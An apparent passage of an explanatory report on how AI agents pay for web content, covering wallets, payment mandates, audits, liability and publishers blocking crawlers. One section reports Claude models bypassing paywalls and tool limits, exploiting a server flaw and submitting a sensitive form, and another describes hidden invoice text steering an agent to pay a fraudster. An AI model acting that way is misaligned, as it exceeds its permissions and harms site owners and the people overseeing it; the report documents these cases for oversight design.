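For cheap pages, a person can approve the plan once instead of approving each payment. If a bad plan would waste the whole $10 allowance, one approval avoids an expected loss of 40 cents, more than twice the cost of interrupting the person. For a $1 plan, it avoids only 4 cents and isn't worth the interruption. Asking is worth more once something looks wrong. If an agent has spent $2 in a few minutes and there is now an even chance of a fault, checking with the person avoids an expected loss of $3.20 from the remaining $8.

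The loss from a purchase can also be much larger than its price. A company's agent that spends a cent on pages about a takeover target could reveal the company's interest. A list of permitted sellers protects against this better than requiring a manager's approval, because a tired manager may approve the payment without considering what it reveals.

### Attention is limited too

The 17-cent figure is based on the assumptions that all questions are equally tiring and that waiting for an answer costs nothing. Two papers from October 2026 drop these assumptions, though neither deals with approving payments.

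Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, give agents an allowance of questions. They charge one unit of attention for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to another if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. They tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users:

| Questions allowed | Attention saved | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
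|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The savings are measured against agents that could ask as often as they liked. Telling the agents to ask sparingly saved only 16%, so the researchers conclude that only a hard cap reliably controls how often a model asks. The best cap was one question for five of the eight models, and two or three for GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, which got more than twice as much out of each unit of attention as any other model.

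These tests exempted confirmations that a company's rules require, so they don't show what happens when a payment system requires approval. They do suggest that an owner should limit how many optional questions an agent can ask and enforce the limit in software. A second review step, which checked each proposed question against the user's earlier answers, saved another 13% of attention with little loss of performance. A shopping agent could use the same step to avoid asking twice whether the user minds paying for weather data.

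Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study one person who supervises several agents. Their model separates the costs of interrupting the person, getting an answer, and waiting. Waiting can easily cost the most. If the person has an even chance of being free in any ten-minute period, the agent waits 20 minutes on average. At $3 an hour, that delay adds $1 to the 17 cents, and the stake at which asking for approval is worthwhile rises from about $4 to about $29.

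Waiting does much less harm if the agent has other work to do. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work left can be right to ask immediately, even when an otherwise identical agent with nothing left to do should first look for the answer itself. A research agent that wants a $50 dataset should therefore ask early and read the cheap pages while it waits.

An agent waiting for a reply can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. In the model, it should keep searching as long as the chance of success times the combined cost of the answer and the remaining wait exceeds the cost of the search. Buying a page is one kind of search, so if an answer would take 17 cents' worth of someone's attention, a one-cent page is worth buying when it has more than a 6% chance of containing the answer, even before counting the wait.

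When several agents have questions for the same person, which one the person should answer first depends on all the others. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in old records, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B and let A's agent search, since that will probably leave them free for the third task. Agents that consider only their own questions ask too often.

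On 864 artificial cases, the method for coordinating questions cut costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that people always answer correctly, which is reasonable for a question about a delivery date but too optimistic for approvals, where the person can also make a mistake.

### Cloudflare's two kinds of wallet

Cloudflare's design puts spending limits in the wallet. As Papper explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, a person holds an Account Wallet and creates Virtual Wallets, which agents operate with an access key. Each Virtual Wallet can have an allowance, a list of permitted sellers and a maximum payment. An agent or employee who reaches a limit can ask someone with authority over the Account Wallet to raise it or provide a one-time top-up. Unusually fast spending can also trigger a review.

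Papper argues that a low spending limit lets an owner give an agent more freedom, because the owner worries less about $10 than about $1,000. If services cost a few cents each to try, $10 is enough to compare many of them. This works best when the owner doesn't restrict the sellers, since an agent limited to approved sellers can't discover new ones. As a compromise, an owner could set up two wallets, one with $9 for known sellers and one with $1 for everybody else.

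The allowance partly answers InfoQ's objection about sequences of payments, since it caps their total cost. But none of the three announced limits would stop an agent from buying the same page a hundred times within that allowance. When Cloudflare announced the wallets in July 2026, customers could claim a username but couldn't yet pay with a wallet.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A wallet's limits are visible mainly to the company that runs it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, instead records the user's permission in signed documents that sellers and payment companies can check. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates version 0.2 to April 2026. Further standards work has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

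The signed documents are called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the payment companies check it. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it directly. If the user wants to leave the agent to it, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out a longer process:

1. The agent drafts the limits. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
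2. That approval produces two "open" mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key.
3. The agent later finds something to buy, and the seller sends it a signed description of the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its own key.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the closed Payment Mandate against the open one and releases a payment token. The seller does the same with the Checkout Mandates.
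6. The seller's payment processor takes the money, and the agent receives signed receipts.

If the seller isn't sure that a purchase fits the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to confirm. An open Payment Mandate for the sailing trip would look roughly like this:

```
{ "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 5 },
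    { "type": "payment.budget",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 10.00 },
    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
      "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 1000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [<the permitted sellers>] } ],
  "cnf": <the agent's public key>,
  "exp": <Sunday evening> }
```

Several details of AP2 suit purchases such as shoes better than web pages. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specifies payment amounts in whole cents, so the protocol can't express Cloudflare's lowest price, a tenth of a cent. The agent may reuse a mandate on demand, or at intervals of a day or longer, but there is no hourly limit. The units are also easy to confuse. The 5 above means five cents, but AP2's example of a budget appears to be in dollars, and the budget's definition doesn't specify the unit. A company that guessed wrong would be off by a factor of 100.

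The budget is also the hardest limit to enforce. A signature proves that the user set a $10 limit, but not how much the agent has already spent, so whoever checks the mandate has to keep a running total. Suppose the agent has spent $9.70 and sends 20-cent requests to two servers at the same moment. If both servers check the old total, both approve the payment, and the agent ends up spending $10.10. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (2026), an individual's IETF draft and not an adopted standard, proposes that the system reserve the money before it acts and count a payment as spent if nobody can tell whether it went through.

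Farigate, a small company, runs a gateway that checks mandates. It records the budget and limits on repeat use but doesn't yet enforce them. According to Lumar, a website-analysis company, AP2 was still in early pilots in late July 2026, with no confirmed outside deployment in live use.

### The card networks' schemes

Visa and Mastercard can enforce spending limits at a point every card payment must pass through. In Visa's Intelligent Commerce scheme, a registered agent gets a stand-in for the card number after Visa checks the agent's signature. Users can set dollar limits, restrict the types of merchant or require the agent to ask for approval, and Visa loads these rules into its payment network, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*.

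Visa supports asking the customer about each purchase. In its *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), the agent lists options and pays only after the customer picks one. But the available limits can be very loose. A sample request in Bank of America's documentation sets an expiry time and declines payments above $10,000, but leaves the preferred merchant and the quantity blank.

Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines in June for much smaller payments, down to a fraction of a cent. Cloudflare, Coinbase and Stripe were among the first supporters. *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop that asks an agent to build its website. The agent proposes a plan and a budget, and the owner approves both once. A program on a blockchain records the spending limit, and the agent then pays photographers and hosting companies with signed vouchers, which they add up and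 settle later. Approving the plan is the better option for small payments, according to the earlier calculation.

Mastercard's format for recording permission, Verifiable Intent, resembles AP2's. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, the user either confirms the final purchase or sets limits within which the agent acts alone. The limits can cover sellers, items, amounts, budgets and repeat purchases. Banks and sellers don't routinely exchange this information today. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to see what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

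### What software can enforce and what the model decides

The designs overlap a good deal in what they can enforce:

| Limit | Cloudflare Wallets, as announced | AP2 version 0.2 | Card networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Allowance | Budget, if the checker keeps a running total | Spending limit (Mastercard) |
| Each payment | Maximum size | Range, in whole cents | Dollar limit (Visa) |
| Rate | Review of unusually fast spending | Daily or slower, or a maximum number of uses | Repeat purchases, such as weekly (Visa) |
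| Sellers | List | List | Types of merchant (Visa) |
| Expiry | None announced | Yes, as short as the task allows | Yes (Visa) |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code to do all the checking, even at a company that otherwise uses language models. A model can exceed a spending limit written in its prompt, as the overspending in EcoAgent-Bench showed. A wallet that refuses payments over the limit doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic, and a seller can't override it with a hidden command.

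Software is worst at enforcing limits on what a payment is for. Code can check that a one-cent payment goes to a permitted weather service, but not whether the forecast helps with the trip. A wallet that receives only the signed x402 message can't even check which page the payment is for. The model also decides whether a free page would be enough and when to stop reading.

Owners can make part of that judgement checkable by giving each task its own wallet. If the wallet holds $2, works with only three sellers and expires on Sunday, the agent can't use it for much besides the trip. Software that sees the full request could also refuse to buy the same unchanged page twice.

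### Passing authority to other agents

A research agent may give part of its work to other agents, which then need their own money. If an agent with a $10 allowance gives five helpers a copy of its permission, and each helper's spending is counted separately, the group can spend $60. If the helpers can do the same, the total has no limit.

Under the IETF draft on bounded capabilities, an agent would transfer spending authority to its helpers instead of copying it. If an agent with $10 gives $1 to each of five helpers, it keeps $5, so the group still can't spend more than $10. Other limits should pass down too, so that a helper can't pay a seller its parent couldn't pay, or keep spending after the parent's permission expires. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents. Until a standard does, an owner can give each helper a separate wallet with a small balance, but has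 to plan how much each one will need.

### Approval, a small budget, or no money at all

Asking the user to approve each payment makes sense for a $200 purchase but not for one-cent pages. The user knows what the purchase is for, and an explicit yes makes it much easier to settle who is responsible afterwards. Most people also seem to want that control, since Mastercard reports that only one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. But with one-cent pages, people could get dozens of requests a day and would probably stop reading them. Approval also wouldn't catch a page with bad information, since the user hasn't read it either.

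Papper's alternative is to let an agent spend freely within a small budget. This works well for cheap pages if the budget caps the combined spending of all the owner's agents. Twenty agents with $10 each can spend $200, and owners who top up wallets out of habit have no real limit. *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), by the head of the FIDO Alliance, calls for verifiable human authorisation and limits, and a single approval of the budget can provide both.

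A third possibility is that the AI company pays for sources and the user's agent holds no money. Nobody can then steal the agent's wallet or trick it into emptying the user's account, and users don't have to think about allowances. The company can also pay less if its licence lets it reuse what it buys. A ten-cent harbour notice reused for a thousand users costs the company ten cents, while a thousand separate agents would pay $100 for it.

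But under a flat subscription the company has a reason to buy too little, and it can't reasonably include a $50 dataset that one user needs once. The company could pay for everything up to a few cents a page and let the user approve the rare larger purchase, where 20 seconds of attention is a small burden compared with the price. This removes most of the user's financial risk, but the user still depends on the company to buy the cheap pages that would improve the answer.

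## Who checks the purchases, and who answers for a bad one?

A spending limit caps what an agent can lose but doesn't show whether the agent bought the right thing. An x402 transfer also reveals little about that, since the public ledger shows only two wallets, an amount and a time. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an audit should start before the transfer and continue after settlement. The audit would combine the payment receipt with the wallet's rules and signed data about what the seller delivered.

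### One disputed purchase

Suppose a charter company asks its agent whether a harbour will be open on Saturday. The agent buys a notice for 10 cents and reports that the harbour is open. The skipper drives there and finds it closed. A useful record of the purchase would contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | "Is the harbour open on Saturday?" |
| Buyer | The charter company, through its trip-planning agent |
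| Seller | notices.example, with its wallet address |
| Offer | "Official harbour notice, updated daily", 10 cents |
| Terms accepted | A saved copy, which promises refunds for out-of-date notices |
| Payment | 10 cents in USDC, with the transaction reference |
| Delivery | The time, a copy of the page and its fingerprint |
| Use | The agent's answer cites the notice |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the page's contents, and changing a single character produces a different code.

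The purchase fitted the task and the amount matched the offer, so the payment was in order. But the saved notice is a month old, and the seller had promised daily updates. If the seller claims the buyer altered the saved copy, the fingerprint can settle the dispute, provided the seller signed it at delivery. A fingerprint recorded only by the buyer wouldn't prove the copy is unaltered, because the buyer could have calculated it from an altered page.

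The seller therefore owes the company 10 cents. The wasted drive is harder to blame on the seller alone, because the notice had its date at the top and the agent relied on it anyway. The company would have to take up that mistake with the agent's supplier.

Existing systems keep only parts of this record. Chowdhury's signed receipt includes a fingerprint of the buyer's request signature, but nothing from the page. In Allen and colleagues' proposed deferred payment scheme, the offer links to the seller's terms, which the seller could later change. Xiong and colleagues describe x402 payments that go into a shared escrow account, which pays the seller later in a separate transfer. A record of the first transfer alone would show the escrow account as the recipient instead of the seller.

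Signatures also can't prove that the agent understood its instructions. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that signed mandates and receipts don't show whether the cart matched the user's request. The record should therefore keep the user's own words and the agent's reason for buying.

### Agents that pay twice

In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Chen, Hsieh and Fu show why an agent shouldn't be the only one keeping its accounts. They work for BlockRun, which sells access to AI models through a gateway. They gave 12 models 80 purchasing tasks each, with simulated sellers but real payments in USDC. Software then compared every charge on the ledger with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report.

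The agents failed 175 of the 960 runs. In 110 of those failures, the main fault was paying twice or paying more than the listed price, and in another 10 it was an incorrect expense report. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the demands it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The three best models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors.

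In one task, a seller asked for another tenth of a cent for a company filing. Sonnet paid it and spent 1.3 cents on the whole task. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for a cent, and spent 2.2 cents in total. Sonnet looks better if you compare only the totals, and at these prices paying again was arguably the cheaper mistake. But a seller who finds that an agent will pay twice has a reason to ask for a third payment.

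### Checking thousands of small payments

Ordinary software can check every payment for the most common problems. Repeat charges and charges above the listed price made up 112 of the 141 successful scams that Chen and colleagues recorded. A wallet could block both by checking its past receipts and the listed price before it pays.

Checking totals can reveal other faults. The payments in the records should add up to the fall in the wallet's balance, and spending on each task and seller should look plausible. An owner can also set an alert to go off when hourly spending reaches three times its usual level, or when new sellers receive more than a tenth of the budget. An alert for every new seller would be useless if the agent is meant to try many of them.

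Somebody still has to judge whether the pages were relevant and up to date, and for that a random sample is enough. If 1% of payments are bad, the chance that a sample of *n* payments contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Payments checked | Chance of finding at least one bad payment |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

The reviewer therefore has to check 299 payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad payment when 1% are bad. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad payment. A reviewer who misses a fifth of them has to check 373.

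The sample size needed hardly depends on the number of payments, so sampling suits a large platform much better than a single user. Checking 299 records at a minute each and $30 an hour costs about $150. A 1% error rate wastes only $1 for a user with 10,000 one-cent payments, but $1,000 a month for a platform with 10 million such payments monthly. The same $150 sample would probably reveal the platform's problem.

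Random sampling can easily miss a problem confined to one small seller. If 20 of a user's 10,000 payments went to a dishonest site, a random sample of 299 would miss all of them more than half the time. A reviewer should also check a few payments to each new seller.

### Getting the money back

A cardholder's bank can reverse a card payment through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. Chargebacks are poorly suited to recovering 10 cents for a single page, because the page may be one line of a $500 bill and processors commonly charge the seller $15 or more for each dispute. With Pay Per Crawl, a chargeback would go first to Cloudflare, which is the merchant of record.

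Buyers who pay in stablecoins generally depend on the seller for a refund. Deferred billing leaves time for a dispute, but the seller then risks a buyer disputing pages it received and used. That risk is a good reason for sellers to issue signed receipts.

*TessPay* (2026) proposes holding the buyer's money in escrow until there is proof that the seller has done the work. In the related *TessIndex* (2026), a group of independent checkers must sign that proof. This could make sense for a $500 report, but for a one-cent page, the checking would cost more than the page. Checkers who can confirm that a file arrived also may not know whether its contents are true.

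A refund may also cover very little of what a bad page cost. On Chen and colleagues' research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of 0.7 cents on data and $2.20 on computing. For cheap pages, it is usually more useful to stop buying from the seller than to seek a refund.

### Who is liable for an unwanted purchase?

The user might claim against the seller, the bank or the company that supplied the agent. Each claim falls under different law, and none of it was written with AI agents in mind.

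Contract law governs the claim against the seller. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of case law, says a computer program can't legally be an agent. It treats the program as a tool and the person who uses it as the party to the contract. Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software on both sides can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. English law generally reaches a similar result, and the EU mostly leaves the question to each country's contract law.

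A user who lets an agent spend $10 on weather data therefore probably has to pay for a useless forecast, unless the seller misdescribed it. The user has a better argument if the seller could see that the purchase broke the user's limits, for example because a signed mandate allowed $5 and the seller charged $50. Two other escape routes are untested:

- The American act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, if that software gave them no chance to correct the error. It isn't clear whether this covers a mistake by the individual's own agent.
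- Consumers in the EU and UK can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days. They lose that right for digital content delivered at once, if they expressly agreed to this and acknowledged the consequence. It isn't clear whether an agent can do either on their behalf.

Banks have to refund unauthorised payments, so a claim against the bank depends on what the customer authorised:

| | When a payment is authorised | The customer's own share of an unauthorised loss | Untested for agents |
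|---|---|---|---|
| US consumers | The customer gave authority, or gave someone access and hasn't told the bank to withdraw it | Usually up to $50 if reported quickly | Whether giving software access counts as giving it to a person |
| EU | The customer consented in the way agreed with the bank | Up to €50, or everything after gross negligence | Whether consent to a budget covers any purchase within it |
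| UK | The customer consented, possibly in advance | Up to £35, or everything after gross negligence | Whether consent survives if a fraudster manipulates the agent |

Under these thresholds, a customer could bear the whole loss if a thief emptied a $10 allowance, even if the payments were clearly unauthorised.

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by RUSI, a British security think tank, illustrates a possible gap in UK rules with a small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text, and the agent pays into the fraudster's account. The bank can argue that the business authorised the payment when it set up the agent, so the rules on unauthorised payments may not apply. The UK also has a refund scheme for people tricked into authorising a bank transfer, but its definition refers to deceiving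 a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived software. The business could be left without a refund under either set of rules. Neither set helps when an agent buys a poor page from an honest seller.

A bank may also lack the evidence to decide. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from an American banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

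Stablecoin users have less protection. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the rules on unauthorised electronic transfers to some stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May. In June 2025 the European Banking Authority, by contrast, advised national regulators to treat some stablecoin transfers on behalf of customers as payment services. A user who holds the only key to a wallet has no provider to ask for a refund in the US or the EU.

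Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering AI agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026). It published its expectations for firms in November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, borrow or invest. Firms have to work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers.

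A claim against the agent's supplier starts with the supplier's terms of service, which often limit its liability. UK consumers can also rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill. Nobody yet knows what that standard requires for an agent that buys web pages. Benchmarks may help courts decide. If they show that one company's agent pays every repeat charge while a rival's refuses them all, the first company will find its agent's behavior hard to defend.

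The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so a user who has only lost money can't claim compensation under them. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Agents that neither pay nor stop

An agent can also bypass an access restriction without paying, which a payment log would not record. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real systems. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own page-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.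 Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

Two weeks later, a case that fits the description of the fee-gated data became public. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) report in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Claude, while collecting public data for an internal statistics project, requested a token without being asked to for a dashboard of vote counts that normally cost money. Georgia's secretary of state's office said the information was available free through its public data hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). A log of the dashboard's replies could show whether Claude received a price or a refusal, but not whether the same data was free elsewhere.

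*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after these incidents. An owner can't cut off a research agent that needs the web, so the agent's network software should log each refusal, any price quoted, and what the agent requested next. It should also record the address that delivered the page, since a shortened link hides the destination.

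Software can then look for pages that an agent was refused but later obtained without a matching payment. Some of these cases will be innocent, such as when the agent found a free copy on another site or used a subscription the user already had. A person should review the rest. An owner who looks only at spending would mistake evading payment for thrift, and a company that trains agents to keep costs down might even reward it.

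Sellers need a record of refusals too. Chowdhury's server issues signed receipts only for pages it delivers, so an agent's owner who wants proof of a refusal has to save the server's reply.

### What purchase records reveal about readers

A complete purchase record is also a reading history. If someone's agent buys pages about a cancer drug, a divorce lawyer and a rival employer in the same week, whoever holds the record can guess a lot about that person. Nearly every US state protects library borrowing records by law, but those laws generally don't cover an AI company or a wallet provider.

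The people who check the spending rarely need all of this. An employer's finance staff can see totals by seller, while the tasks and page addresses stay encrypted unless there is a dispute. Replacing each address with a fingerprint made with a secret key also keeps people without the key from identifying the page. An ordinary fingerprint offers little protection, because anyone with a list of the site's pages can calculate all the fingerprints and look for a match.

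Sellers need even less information. In Chowdhury's design, each site can receive a different pseudonym for the same user. A site can then recognise a returning subscriber without learning their name, and two sites can't match that subscriber by comparing pseudonyms.

An independent record-keeper makes the evidence more reliable but gives another company access to the reading history. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) raises the questions of what privacy duties such a record-keeper should have and who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. Deleting records early protects readers, but customers in the EU and UK have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A reasonable compromise is to keep the amounts, sellers and keyed fingerprints for that period and delete the tasks and page copies after a few weeks, unless there is a dispute. A user who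 discovers a bad purchase six months later could then prove the payment but might not be able to prove why the agent made it.

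## Do paid gates leave models with better or worse information?

Charging AI companies could give models better information by helping to fund good pages, which cost money to make. If AI answers take away the visitors who used to pay for those pages, publishers will make fewer of them unless somebody else pays. But charging could also leave models with worse information, because publishers with the best pages have the most reason to charge and many AI companies won't pay. Their models would then have only the pages that remained free. Both arguments can be right, because AI companies that pay will have access to pages that the others don't.

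### A model in which the best sites close first

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models the second argument mathematically. In the model, publishers differ in quality, *q*, which runs from 0 to 1, and each one either stays open to an AI search service's crawler or closes.

An open publisher of quality *q* earns *r*(1 − *e*)*q*, where *r* is the income per unit of quality from a full flow of search visitors and *e* is the share of a page's value that the AI service keeps by answering the question itself. A closed publisher earns *wq* − *k*, where *w* is the income per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and licences, and *k* is the cost of closing, which is the same for every publisher.

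Suppose *r* = 1, *w* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.2, and the AI service keeps most of the value, so that *e* = 0.8:

| Quality | Income if open | Income if closed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.02 | Stays open |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Stays open, though it earns the same either way |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.34 | Closes |

Every publisher with quality above 0.5 closes to free crawling. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average among publishers that stay open falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The best publishers close first because their income from alternatives grows with quality, while the cost of closing doesn't.

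No publisher closes until *e* reaches 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the alternatives pay more per unit of quality than search visitors do, but the difference doesn't cover the cost of closing, even for the best publisher.

### When the free pool dies out

Publishers that stay open earn less, so they produce less. Peyronnet assumes that they also shift towards pages that go out of date quickly, such as live data, because an AI service gets the most out of pages that last. As *e* rises, the free pool therefore gains less new content, and its existing content loses value faster. Once the pool loses value faster than new content can replace it, it shrinks towards nothing.

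In Peyronnet's numerical example, closing costs 0.3. Publishers start to close when *e* reaches 0.70, and the pool dies out above about 0.74. If closing costs only 0.2 and the other values stay the same, that limit falls to about 0.66. At *e* = 0.8, new content would then add at most 3% to the pool each period, while decay would remove 13%. A tool that makes blocking cheaper helps each publisher that uses it but makes the free pool more fragile.

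Competition between AI companies makes this worse. In the same example, with closing at 0.3, a single company that cares about the long run would choose an *e* of about 0.54. Five such companies would settle at 0.69 and fifty at 0.72, because each gains from its own extraction but shares the damage with the others. A company that considers only today's answer quality may go past the limit.

Peyronnet discusses seven remedies. An AI company acting alone could guarantee sites a minimum number of visits or leave the full details behind the link. Under contracts, AI companies could pay for each crawl, for new work instead of the archive, or for each source's contribution to an answer. Publishers could also bargain together, and a regulator could give machine-readable terms legal force. Payment helps keep good publishers in the pool, but each company still has a reason to extract too much, so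 Peyronnet recommends combining payment with a lower *e*.

All of this is theory, and nobody has measured *e* for the web as a whole. Peyronnet cites an estimate that Google's AI Overviews cut visits to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. That is far below the level at which anyone would close in these examples, yet many news sites already turn AI crawlers away. One likely reason is that real publishers have more choices than the model includes. A newspaper can disallow OpenAI's training crawler and still get visitors from Google, so it loses much less than it would by closing altogether.

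### Open to those who pay

The model also leaves out paid gates, which close a site to free crawlers and open it to paying ones, as Peyronnet acknowledges. They are easy to add to the example above. Suppose AI companies pay every publisher in proportion to its quality. At *e* = 0.8, a payment of 0.2*q* is enough to stop even the best publisher from closing completely, because it would earn 0.4 either way. The companies would hand back a quarter of the value they would otherwise keep.

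Current prices are far below that. In the earlier comparison with advertising, bots paying a cent a page added about 2% to a site's income from human visitors. A payment of that size, 0.02*q*, raises the quality at which publishers start to close only from 0.50 to 0.53.

In the model, by contrast, licence income encourages publishers to close, because it counts as an alternative to search visitors. If better licences raised *w* from 0.6 to 0.8, every publisher with quality above 0.33 would close, and the average quality of the free pool would fall to 0.17. But a company that bought all the licences could still read everything.

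*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that some newspapers, including The Wall Street Journal, The Times and Le Monde, let OpenAI's crawlers in under licensing agreements but disallowed other popular AI crawlers. Studies that count blocked crawlers therefore overstate how much content a company with many licences has lost, because it can still collect articles from newspapers that block its competitors.

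### What blocking costs a publisher

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) offers some evidence on what publishers lose by blocking AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman followed 30 large news sites, 24 of which eventually disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt. Because the sites did this at different times, the researchers could compare the change in visits at sites that had just blocked crawlers with the change at sites that hadn't.

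Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. Estimates from two traffic-tracking services and a panel of American households were all between 6% and 7%. The panel matters most because it records only people, not bots, but its estimate is the least certain, ranging from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. After about 20 weeks the effect was no longer statistically significant, and Zhao and Berman found no fall among sites ranked 101st to 500th.

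The researchers suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked sites less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. That would be a surprisingly large effect, since chatbots sent news sites few visitors at the time. But when the researchers assigned made-up blocking dates at random, they didn't find a similar fall in visits. The analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, so blocking could affect visits quite differently now.

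If the result holds, it weakens Peyronnet's prediction a little. In the model, every publisher loses the same amount by closing, so the best leave first, but in the study the largest sites seem to have lost the most. The study can't show what happens to a site that charges, because such a site may still appear in the answers of companies that pay.

### Who turns AI crawlers away

Reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites, as the model predicts. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

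Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same organisation's ratings for 3,668 news outlets, so the two studies aren't fully independent. They found these shares disallowing GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler:

| Type of outlet | Share disallowing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
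| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

If reputable sites published ten times as much text as misinformation sites, misinformation would make up 9% of the total. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites and 4.8% of the misinformation sites disallowed GPTBot in their robots.txt files. If OpenAI obeyed all of those files and had no licences, misinformation's share of the text it could collect would rise to 17%.

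But the two groups refused at nearly the same rate when Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot. 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the others refused. Under an older Anthropic name, 18.0% of the reputable sites refused, compared with 10.2% of the others. The large gap in robots.txt therefore affects mainly the companies that respect such files. If mostly reputable sites install gateways that enforce their rules, the gap could also widen for companies that ignore robots.txt.

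### Does the remaining text lean to one side?

It is harder to establish whether the remaining text has a political slant. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted 15,200 websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites that both parties shared, 18.5% disallowed GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the strongly partisan sites on either side, so blocking removes a larger share of the middle than of the left or the right.

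The researchers then looked at FineWeb, a widely used collection of English training text drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Strongly partisan sites supplied 27.7% of its text in the 2020 release and 31.0% in the 2025 release. The paper also reports much larger increases from before 2023 to after, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, but doesn't reconcile them with the smaller change.

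Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't conclude that blocking caused the shift, since the web itself changed over those years. They also found no sign that the text had become less educational. A model that scores passages for educational value put 8.3% of FineWeb above its threshold before 2022 and 9.7% since.

### What models lose in training

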